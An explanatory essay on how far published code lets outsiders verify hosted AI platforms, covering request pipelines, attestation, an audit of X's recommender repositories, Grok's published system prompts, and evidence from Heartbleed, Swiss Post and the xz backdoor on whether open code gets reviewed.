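# Open-source code in hosted AI platforms: trust, verification and community contribution

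## What a hosted AI platform is made of, and what published code can show

A hosted AI platform is an artificial-intelligence service that runs on its operator's computers and that people use over a network. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. A user's request travels to a data centre, and an answer comes back. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing such services, starts from the problem that customers cannot see which model the operator has deployed or how it runs. If an operator promises to use a certain model, or to delete conversations afterwards, the customer ordinarily has no way to check that it does.

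Some operators respond by publishing code. Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. Its supporters have long argued that outsiders can inspect the code for faults and hidden behaviour, and can help to build it. Both arguments were first made about programs that people run on their own machines. A hosted platform runs its code on remote computers, and the model, which affects the answer most, is not code in the ordinary sense. How useful the published code is therefore depends on which part of the platform it covers.

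### One request, there and back

A request begins in a client: a web page, a phone app or a command-line program. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is a useful example because its source is public. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the client puts into a request: the user's message, instructions for the particular model, a list of tools the model may ask to use (such as one for running shell commands), and a note of the folder the user is working in. Some of this comes from a settings file on the user's machine, and the rest is code and text in the Codex repository. The repository doesn't show what happens after the client sends the request to OpenAI's servers.

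A request first reaches the operator's gateway, which checks the account and passes the request to one of many machines. Ubicloud, a cloud company that hosts openly available models, describes such an endpoint, which receives the prompt and chooses which copy of the model-running software will serve it. Much of a gateway's behaviour depends on settings, such as which pool of machines takes which requests, and the operator can change those settings without changing the gateway's code.

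The server then turns the package into the prompt, the full text that the model receives. At this stage the operator can add a system prompt, standing instructions that take priority over the user's. In the Codex case, Bolin explains, the client supplies the tools and the instructions, but the server controls the content of the system message. A reader of the open client can therefore see what goes into the prompt except for the system message, which carries the most weight. Many operators also run filters that screen the request, and later the answer, for content they prohibit. A filter may be a list of rules, which is code, or a small model.

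The prompt then reaches the inference engine, the program that runs the model. The hosting company Infomaniak has traced a request through vLLM, an open-source engine. An API server receives the request and passes it to a core process, where a scheduler decides when to run it and allocates memory. The graphics processor then computes a token (a word or part of one), which goes back to the client, and the process repeats for every token. Each computation uses the model's weights, the values it learned in training, which determine the answer. The weights are separate from the engine's code, so Ubicloud, which loads Llama 4 into its copies of vLLM, could load another model into the same code. Reading all of the engine's code therefore shows how a model runs on it but almost nothing about what the model will reply.

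When returning a response, the platform may write logs and store the conversation. Code produces the logs, and settings determine how much they contain and how long they are kept. Who may open them depends largely on human practice, though software can enforce part of it. Published client code can give some evidence about storage. Codex, for example, resends the whole conversation with every request, partly so that OpenAI's servers need not keep it for customers who have opted into "Zero Data Retention". Anyone can confirm from the source that the client resends the conversation, but that code can't show whether the server actually keeps nothing.

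Faults in several of these places have changed what users received. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three separate changes, which looked to users like a single vague decline. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning setting from high to medium. Separately, a bug in the code made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour. The third change was a sentence in the system prompt that capped the length of replies, which lowered scores by 3% in one later evaluation.

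Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes earlier faults deeper in the servers. A routing error at first sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong machines. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A latent bug in a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, sometimes excluded the most probable next token from consideration. Nobody could have found any of these faults by reading the client's code, and the compiler fault would have been hard to find even in the server's source code, because the error arose during compilation.

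### Source, build, hash and licence

Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* quotes the traditional test, that source must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". A build is the process that turns source into a program that runs, and the word also covers the resulting program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates the difference. Anthropic distributes it as a package in which, as *Inside Claude Code* explains, a bundling tool has scrambled the source files. Users could run this build but did not have the source until March 2026, when version 2.1.88 was accidentally released with a source map, a file that can be used to undo the scrambling. The Hacker News (2026) counted nearly 2,000 source files and more than 512,000 lines.

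A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Two people can check whether they have the same program by comparing hashes instead of the programs themselves. Apple publishes the hashes of all the code on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which run larger models for iPhones and Macs, in a public log. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that calculates the hash of a secret weight file, so that outsiders can link the model now running to one that has passed a test without the vendor revealing the file. A hash only identifies a file, so it can't show whether a program is malicious.

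Licences determine what people may do with published code. The G7 digital ministers' non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* (2026) defines an open source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions. Codex CLI is open source. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations install for their staff, is source-available. Its code is public, but since version 0.6.6, released in April 2025, anyone serving more than 50 users must keep its name and logo on display unless they obtain permission or buy a licence. According to its documentation, this condition falls outside the Open Source Initiative's criteria. The condition hardly affects someone who only wants to inspect the code, but it matters to a company that wants to run a modified copy under its own name.

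Open-weight describes a model whose developer has published the learned numbers, or weights, under an open source licence. According to The DropTimes, one example is Meta's Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Where the licence restricts use, the G7 text's preferred term is "Weights Available AI". A Linux Foundation report of July 2025 compares releasing weights alone to releasing a compiled program without its source. The comparison seems right in that nobody can learn from the weights how the developer made them. However, it slightly understates how easily weights can be changed, because developers routinely retrain published weights, which is far easier than editing a compiled program.

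A platform can combine open and closed components in almost any way. Codex pairs an open client with a closed service. Ubicloud runs an open engine with open weights. The server in *Attestable Audit* is open, but its model is secret. Each of the three could be called an "open-source AI platform", but a buyer would learn very little from that phrase. The G7 ministers ask that anyone who describes an AI as open at least state which components are available, and a written requirement to publish code should likewise specify which components it covers.

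### Three claims that people run together

When an operator points to its published code as a reason for confidence, it is usually inviting the user to accept three things at once:

- The published code behaves well.
- The published code is what runs on the servers.
- The operator handles users' data as it has promised.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 account of the service of that name, sets two separate requirements. Researchers must be able to check the system's guarantees against Apple's public promises, and to confirm that the software in production is the software they inspected. Apple notes that even a service built only from open-source software would not meet the second requirement, because no widely deployed method then let a user's device confirm what a server was running.

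A hypothetical small company offers a chatbot for medical questions and publishes its server code. The published code holds each conversation in memory, sends the reply and then erases everything. Two security firms review it and correctly report that it is sound. But the company's servers run a version with one extra line that copies every message into a database, and once a month an employee sells the contents to an advertiser. The public repository would look the same if the servers ran the published code and nobody sold the data.

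The data promise can also fail while the second claim holds. Apple gives two examples that don't require bad intent. A load balancer that decrypts traffic at the edge of the network may log thousands of requests while engineers are troubleshooting, and an administrator who backs up a failing server may copy users' data along with everything else. Neither involves a change to the AI server's code. Closed code isn't evidence of misconduct, since an operator that publishes nothing may still keep every promise it makes, but users have to take its word for it.

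### Trust and verification

Here, trusting an operator means relying on its word, while verifying means being able to find out if that word is broken. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft (2023), describes what a user who trusts nobody would have to do to verify a program fully. The user would download the source, every library it depends on and every build tool, and review all of it for back doors. The user would then rebuild the program, calculate its hash and compare that with the hash reported by the server's hardware. The paper concludes that this is impossible in practice, because reviewers miss critical flaws for years and cloud services often change weekly, sometimes urgently, to fix a security hole.

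Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose instead that every version leave a permanent trace. The operator enters each release in a public record that it can add to but cannot rewrite without being noticed, and the user's software refuses to connect to any version missing from the record. Only a limited number of organisations will have the resources to audit the recorded versions, but their audits benefit everyone because all users rely on the same record. An operator that wanted to show auditors a clean version while routing one journalist's requests to a doctored one would have to enter the doctored version in the public record, or the journalist's software would refuse to connect. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues claim that this deters tampering but not that it prevents it, since an audit may come after the harm.

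So most users don't need to read the code, provided that somebody competent does and can speak up. Freedom of the Press Foundation says that people with the know-how can check the code running in Confer, an encrypted chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal. Users can also check how a tool behaves. When Claude Code's quality declined in 2026, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which showed the agent editing sooner and researching less. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's later account did not confirm every claim she made, though the symptoms matched closely. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible, and everybody else received those fixes too.

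Verification reduces the number of parties a user must trust, but it doesn't remove them all. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) presents a chat system that aims to keep conversations hidden from the cloud company hosting the model. Its designers still trust the chip makers, Nvidia and AMD, and the chips' built-in software. Their demonstration also required trust in Microsoft's cloud because it ran on closed Microsoft code. Users can fairly ask any operator which parties they must still trust.

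### Stallman's objection

An older argument, made by Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, is that publishing a server's code addresses the wrong problem. Stallman argues that if a person with all the necessary programs, data and computers could do a job without contacting anyone else's machine, the job is their own computing and they ought to control it. His clearest example is translation, and by the same test drafting a letter or summarising one's own notes with a chatbot would also count. In a revision of the essay, Stallman (2013) gave the practice of handing such work to another party's server its present name, "Service as a Software Substitute".

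He regards this as worse than ordinary closed software. Users of a closed program have a copy of it, while users of a service have no copy, must send their data for the service to work, and cannot stop the operator from changing the software at any time. In his view, publishing the server's code solves none of these problems, because free programs on a server "liberate the server operator, but not the server's users". He grants that publication helps the community, since skilled people can set up similar servers of their own, so he recommends the GNU Affero licence for server programs. He advises everyone else to run their own copy, on their own machine or on a rented one whose software they control.

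Stallman's objection about control holds, because even a user who could prove exactly what a server runs would have no power to change it. But he also claims that users cannot ascertain what a server really does, and advances in engineering could make that claim false. Remote attestation, in which a server's hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, is an attempt to do this. A user might then know what a service does with a request while having no say in it, which could be enough for someone worried mainly about confidentiality.

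Language models also reduce the benefit that Stallman grants. A skilled reader can start a similar server from published code, but if the weights are secret, the new server has no equivalent model to run, so the freedom to leave is much less useful. People who lack the hardware for a large model can rent a server and choose its software themselves, which Stallman counts as using their own computer, but they still won't have the secret weights. He accepts that some groups must use somebody else's server, and says they should pick operators they have reason to trust beyond a commercial relationship. He also warns that a contract is no protection unless the customer could really sue and could detect a breach, which is the purpose of verification.

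Someone who is going to use a hosted platform regardless can start by checking what the operator has published and which parts of the platform that code covers. The next questions, in order, are whether outside experts find the faults in such code, whether the program was built from that source, and whether the server runs that program. The code review comes before the server check because proof that a server runs a certain program means little if nobody has examined the program. Platform code alone cannot settle the last two questions, which are which model answers and where the user's data goes.

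## Finding out what has been published and what is missing

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the app. The feed is a hosted AI service because it runs on X's machines and machine-learning models largely decide which posts come first. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) of the University of St. Gallen examined the code and listed what was missing. A 2025 review of 176 earlier algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code directly, and it dealt with news apps.

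X has two public repositories, which are easy to confuse. X published the older one, twitter/the-algorithm, in March 2023 and last updated it substantially in September 2025. The newer one, xai-org/x-algorithm, is a rewrite that appeared in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer audited the older repository because X's help pages referred to it and the rewrite hadn't come out when the audit began. Their findings describe the 2025 code and don't apply to anything X has published since.

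### Walking back from the timeline

The older repository has about 615,000 lines of code, mostly Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it isn't realistic, and someone who managed it would still miss most of what shapes the feed, because X left out the weights, thresholds, experiment settings and prompts. Bekavac and Mayer instead begin with the timeline that a user sees and follow each decision upstream to the code and data that produce it. They call this a backwards walk, and it has five steps:

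1. List what to inspect. The auditor reads the operator's help pages and its staff's public posts, and notes which components they describe as live or recently changed. These statements only help to choose targets and don't count as evidence of what the code does.
2. Enter the code at the visible end, where it assembles the timeline, and follow the connections to each component on the list.
3. Check reachability. A repository can contain code that nothing calls, so the auditor keeps only what the live pipeline can reach.
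4. Trace every signal to its producer, until the trail either resolves inside the repository or ends at an outside service, an unpublished module or a setting stored elsewhere.
5. Give each component a tier of inspectability, and record every unresolved dependency as a dead end, meaning a point where the published code depends on something the operator did not publish.

The two researchers tied every claim to one commit (a saved set of changes to a repository) and made sure that a public archive held a copy. X released its whole 2025 update as a single commit, which added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195, so they could see what was new by comparing it with the previous version. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references across files, then checked the results against the code themselves. They don't claim to have covered everything.

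An auditor could trace very little of many AI products in the same way. In OpenAI's Codex, an auditor who started from the model's reply would almost immediately have to stop, at the point where the open client connects to the company's servers.

### Four tiers of inspectability

Bekavac and Mayer sort components by how much an outsider can learn about them:

| Tier | What the operator has published | Example from X's 2025 code | What stays unknown |
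|---|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation score to a range of 0 to 100 | Nothing about how the formula works |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, with the working values set elsewhere | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | How strongly it acts in production |
| III. Interface only | The call to an outside service or model | The component that attaches labels from Grok, a language model, to each post | How Grok arrives at the labels |
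| IV. Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts | Who fills the table, and by what criteria |

X's reputation formula is fully inspectable, so anyone can calculate a score from an account's raw PageRank, a measure of its position in the network of follows. The formula multiplies the natural logarithm of the PageRank by 5.21, adds 130 and rounds the result. An account with a raw PageRank of one millionth therefore scores 58, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. The formula is in the top tier, but readers can't reproduce the raw PageRank because X didn't publish the data and job settings behind it.

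A component's tier is unrelated to its importance. X publishes the full rule that drops posts older than 48 hours, but only the interfaces of the more important models that rank the remaining posts.

### One reply, followed through the code

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the tiers by following a reply from an account with a paid blue checkmark to a viewer who doesn't follow that account. A service called tweet-mixer finds the reply by merging about 35 sources of posts from outside the viewer's network. Settings determine which sources run (tier II). Hard-coded rules then discard the reply if it is too old, a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen (tier I). Next, the system looks up the author's verification status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of these come from services outside the release (tier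 III).

An external model named Navi then predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that this viewer will like the post or reply to it. The code multiplies each probability *p* by a ranking weight *w* and adds up the results:

base score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅

Ranking weights are settings that X's staff choose to set how much each action counts in a post's score. They differ from a model's learned weights, and X withheld both. The repository defines 30 ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0. Running the formula with those defaults would give every post a score of zero, so the values that order the feed must come from somewhere else.

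Two multipliers follow. The code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

A reply with a base score of 8 would drop to 4.5, whereas an original post from the same stranger with the same base score would drop only to 6. However, both multipliers are defaults, which X can override while the system is running and can set differently for different groups of users. If production used 0.9 and 0.5, the reply would keep 45% of its score, and if it used 1.0 for both, the reply would keep its full score. An auditor can therefore report that the code can lower the scores of strangers' replies, but not that X lowers them by 44%.

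After ranking, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence, if X has switched them on. The system then combines the remaining posts with advertisements and about twenty other modules. One of these modules, a video carousel, relies on a product whose code is missing entirely.

### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the live pipeline can reach:

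- Four are models or scores: Navi, an alternative ranking model called Phoenix, the service that scores shared interests, and the inputs to the reputation score.
- Three concern Grok: the prompts and model that produce its labels, the definitions of the labels, and the identifiers of its topic categories, which X redacted.
- Four are things X maintains elsewhere: the table of evergreen posts, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the gold, grey and older verification marks, and the video product.
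- Two are settings: the production values of the 30 ranking weights, and the switches that turn Grok's labels, Phoenix and several other features on or off.

Nothing in the release explains what Grok counts as "spam" or "low quality". The missing definitions matter because a label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer point to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which had a "safety blocklist" that included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

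X's treatment of the blue checkmark became harder to inspect between 2023 and 2025, even though X published more code. The first release, in 2023, had explicit boosts for accounts that paid for the checkmark. By default, it multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts were gone, and the ranking model instead received the author's verification status as an input. Paying might still raise a post's score, or lower it, by an amount that outsiders can't determine from the code.

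A feature can be present in the code without affecting which posts users see. Grok, for example, can label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and the released code is consistent with that, since no filter or ranking step reads the label. But the code can log how many posts of each kind it served to a particular user. This logging is off by default, and readers can't tell from the repository whether X has turned it on or what it does with the logs.

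Some omissions are reasonable. Bekavac and Mayer accept that operators have trade secrets, and that publishing every moderation threshold would help people evade moderation. But they object that outsiders cannot judge which omissions those reasons justify. They suggest that vetted researchers could use the inventory as a list of questions to put to X under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Publishing the production settings would move the tier II components into tier I. Grok is harder to audit because an auditor would need its prompts, its weights and the labels X has stored. X generates the labels once per post, and an auditor who ran Grok again might get a different label, since a language model's output can vary from run to run.

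### Code that no longer runs

The reachability check proved useful with X's 2025 update, which rebuilt the feed around a single pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. The old pipelines' files refer to 36 settings that the current version doesn't define. All 36 were in the July 2023 version, so the references were left over from a partial update rather than signs that X was hiding something.

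One setting let verified authors reach strangers without the like or follow usually required from someone in the viewer's network. Others filtered out posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer say that without this check they would have reported mechanisms that the 2025 pipeline no longer runs.

The check covers only the pipelines registered in the release, and X may deploy others. The published code also goes out of date. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository received only two substantive updates between then and the audit. Amnesty International (2025) published a technical assessment of X's public recommender code a year after the 2024 UK riots. The latest substantive update available at that point was from July 2023, about a year before the riots.

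### The rewritten repository

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertisements, and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes for developers. The first version of xai-org/x-algorithm came out ten days later. Unlike the 2023 code, the new system had almost no hand-written ranking rules and relied on a model based on Grok, according to AlternativeTo's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. PPC Land (2026) found a single commit with no development history, tests, trained model or training data. The release also omitted the values of the ranking weights and the advertising code Musk had promised.

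Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X said it had left out the ranking weights "for security reasons". In 2023, X had published figures in a companion repository under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and that such releases give "a pretense that they're being transparent". Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm". The model had replaced the hand-written rules, so the release omitted most of the algorithm.

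The security reason has some basis, since people do use ranking formulas to promote their own posts. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about the 2023 release, argues that this risk doesn't in principle justify keeping a formula secret, because a platform can detect gaming and make its ranking more resistant to it. X published the values seven months after withholding them.

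X released an earlier update on 15 May 2026. It included a model that outsiders could download, but *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) describes this as a 3 GB toy with two layers, and X still withheld the production model. Running the toy shows how the parts fit together, but not how the production model would rank a given post. At that point the repository had two commits. Musk's schedule called for about four updates after the first release by then, so X had already fallen behind unless it had merged several updates into one.

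In July Musk went further and promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. This time Musk also said that independent third parties would confirm that the running system matched the public code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) that, as of 25 July, X had not named the auditors or explained how the audit would work.

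The release of 13 August addressed much of the criticism. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that put the codebase at 10 to 15 times its previous size. X added the ranking weights, the filters, more of the core ranking system and a tool that lets some users see whether X has labelled their accounts or posts. The release was still the code for a feed and, by TechCrunch's description, not the entire codebase that Musk had promised.

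With the values public, outsiders could do sums that the 2025 code did not allow, and some of them did the wrong ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, gives ranking weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for a report. A claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. The weights, however, multiply predicted probabilities and not counts of what people have done. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it:

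(0.5 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.01) − (234 × 0.0001) = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234 = 0.0766

Here the like and the reply contribute equally, although the reply's weight is ten times larger, and the possible report subtracts less than either of them adds. Antipov's (2026) headline, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), is right about the weights but could lead readers to make the same mistake of assuming that a larger weight means a larger contribution.

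The August code also shows why the two repositories need to be treated separately. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a single discount factor of 0.75 that applies both to strangers' posts and to replies from accounts the viewer follows. A stranger's reply would then apparently keep 75% of its score, not the 56.25% that the older repository's defaults give.

The code is still being updated, and its weights have changed. Mick, who reads each release with Claude's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026. The December release changed 211 files and added code to withhold points from posts that fish for replies. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was live, because the public code lacks the last switch that controls it, but thinks it probably is. The 2025 code had the same kind of gap, though the December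 release is otherwise much better.

### Grok's published prompts

A system prompt is a few pages of text at most, so it should be far easier to publish than a recommender. xAI, Musk's AI company, began publishing its prompts after 14 May 2025, when its chatbot Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub.

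In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, looked for the cause in the published prompts. His best guess was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later he noted that xAI had blamed different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That text was not in xAI's published prompt history. Willison had therefore picked the wrong lines, and he could not have learned from the published history that others existed.

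Willison blamed this on xAI's process, which he called inadequate because somebody had to publish each prompt by hand. He recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. The repository was still of some use, because when xAI changed the prompts again within days, to stop Grok from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, outsiders could read the exact wording of the fix. But they can't tell from a voluntary record like this whether anything is missing. Microsoft's researchers proposed a record for server software that would expose gaps, because a user's program checks it before connecting.

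Even a complete set of prompts would leave much unexplained. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The outlet suspected that the model had been trained further or that some other control on the server was responsible. When someone asked for openness about those controls too, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin answered "Good point". Willison passes on a related doubt from the developer Ian Bicking, who argued that the prompt was unlikely to be the whole cause of the July posts because a change of prompt doesn't push other models into racism.

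### A checklist for taking stock

Someone assessing a release, or writing down what a release must contain, can put these questions to it:

- Which repository is this, which commit, and when did the operator run that version in production?
- Which components does an answer pass through on its way to the user, and can the live service reach each of them?
- For each component, did the operator publish the logic and its values, the logic alone, only a call to something else, or only a name?
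- Which settings are defaults, and will the operator supply the production values with a date?
- What exactly is missing at each dead end, and what question would it answer?
- Do prompts and settings reach the public repository automatically, or does an employee have to remember to copy them?

Some signs of a poor release are visible within minutes. A history with only one commit, as in the January 2026 release, doesn't show how the system developed and suggests a one-off publication. Without version numbers and dates, readers can't tell which code was live on a given day. If the defaults are all zero or "off", the values that matter are somewhere else. Old code left unmarked beside new code can lead to false findings.

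Another useful check is whether the code builds. In the README for the older repository, X says that it included build files for most components but no top-level build file, and that it planned to add a more complete build system. Outsiders who can't build a working program from the source can't test it as a whole or compare it with what the operator runs.

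## Whether outside experts find the faults in open code

Even a complete release only gives outsiders the chance to look for faults. Many people assume that somebody will look, and there are about three decades of evidence on whether anyone does.

### Linus's law and Kerckhoffs's principle

The optimistic view comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how volunteers built the Linux operating system and then tested their methods by running an email project, fetchmail. Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) contains the line "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", known as Linus's law after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds. Its longer version is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. This prediction about public code is hard to refute, since a defender can always say that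 a fault survived because too few people were looking.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote in an 1883 essay on military ciphers that a cipher system must not depend on its design being secret and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, because an army can change a stolen key far more easily than it can replace a whole system.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the enemy already has the design. On a hosted platform, users' data should therefore stay safe even if the server code leaks. Code does leak, as when Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source in March 2026. The principle doesn't require publication, however, or guarantee that readers will find faults.

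### Three faults in public code

Heartbleed, a fault in the open-source library OpenSSL, is the standard counterexample to Linus's law. A large share of websites use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. One contributor left out a check on the length of a message, a second developer reviewed the change without noticing, and the faulty version came out in March 2012. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found the fault independently, and the OpenSSL project announced it on 7 April 2014, just over two years after the release. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, estimated that about half a million sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

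The code had been public all that time, but hardly anyone had the job of reading it. OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) reports a speech in which Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, asked why damaging faults were turning up in open code if Linus's law was true. He answered that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

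On 7 February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new version of its electronic voting system, built by the Spanish company Scytl. Readers had to register and accept limits on when they could publish what they found. More than 3,000 people signed up for Swiss Post's hacking contest at about the same time, but the most serious discovery came from a few cryptographers. On 12 March, 33 days after the release, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that an insider could defeat the system's verification.

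The system shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter, and each shuffle must come with a mathematical proof that no vote was changed. Because of a mistake in how the software set up the proof, whoever ran a shuffle could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed. Swiss Post replied that an attacker would have needed control of its own secured systems, and that the fault had been found in 2017 but Scytl had not fully corrected it. Researchers soon reported more flaws, including one in the version that some cantons already used, and Swiss Post withdrew the system before the votes in May. Publication forced Swiss Post to act within weeks, after two years in which private knowledge of the fault had not led to a full repair.

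The xz backdoor of 2024 differs from both cases because someone planted it on purpose. xz is a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful changes in 2021, won the maintainer's trust and gained permission to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given its owner access to a large number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days after the release and before most systems had adopted that version.

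Freund needed more than the published source to find the xz backdoor. He was running xz on a machine he controlled and could measure what it did. Users of a hosted platform can't attach measuring tools to the operator's server, and a half-second delay in a chatbot's answer would look like the effect of ordinary traffic. An operator that wants this kind of help has to publish code that outsiders can build and run themselves, which they could not do with X's 2025 release.

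### What studies of developers and reviewers found

Individual cases can support either side, so researchers have looked for patterns across whole projects. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared known vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 with logs of who changed each file, to test whether having many developers makes code safer, as Linus's law suggests, or less safe. Files changed by otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to contain a vulnerability. They took this as support for Linus's law, presumably because such groups share less of what they know. But files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

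In *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security* (2010), the two researchers repeated the analysis with 18 more months of Linux data and added the PHP programming language and the network analyser Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files. In his doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely suggests that this is because each new developer makes it harder to communicate, coordinate and pass on knowledge.

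I would be wary of reading these numbers as a refutation of Raymond.

Busy files are often large and important, and people who hunt for faults look hardest at important files. Both studies count known vulnerabilities, so a file in which outsiders have found and reported ten faults looks worse than a file that nobody has examined. The studies also count the people who changed a file, while Raymond's claim is about people who read and test it.

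*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. However, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

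One reason may be that vulnerabilities are unlike ordinary bugs. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015), in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, also studied Chromium and found that the files with the most bugs per line were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities per line. Users run into ordinary bugs and complain about them, but a vulnerability may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it, so having many users does little to expose it.

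*Is open source security a myth* (Schryen, 2011) cites a study of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Vulnerabilities already in the code when the study period began had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, which Schryen thought seemed to refute Raymond. Schryen's own comparison of eight open and nine closed packages found no significant difference in the severity of their vulnerabilities. A buyer therefore shouldn't give an operator much credit just for publishing its code, and should ask who has reviewed the code and what security experience they have.

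### The cost of reading

Expert review is slow. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, who studied the effect of reviews on software quality, recommended in 2009 that reviewers read no more than 200 lines an hour. SmartBear, which sells code-review tools, advises 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes. Even at 200 to 400 lines an hour, which is on the fast side of that advice, a single pass through the 844,530 lines of Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, would take:

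844,530 ÷ 400 ≈ 2,100 hours

844,530 ÷ 200 ≈ 4,200 hours

One person working 1,800 hours a year would need between 14 and 28 months to read all the code. At $100 an hour, the review would cost roughly $210,000 to $420,000, and the operator would have changed much of the code before it was finished. Human auditors therefore read selectively, as Bekavac and Mayer did when they worked backwards through X's code from the timeline.

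### What AI reviewers find

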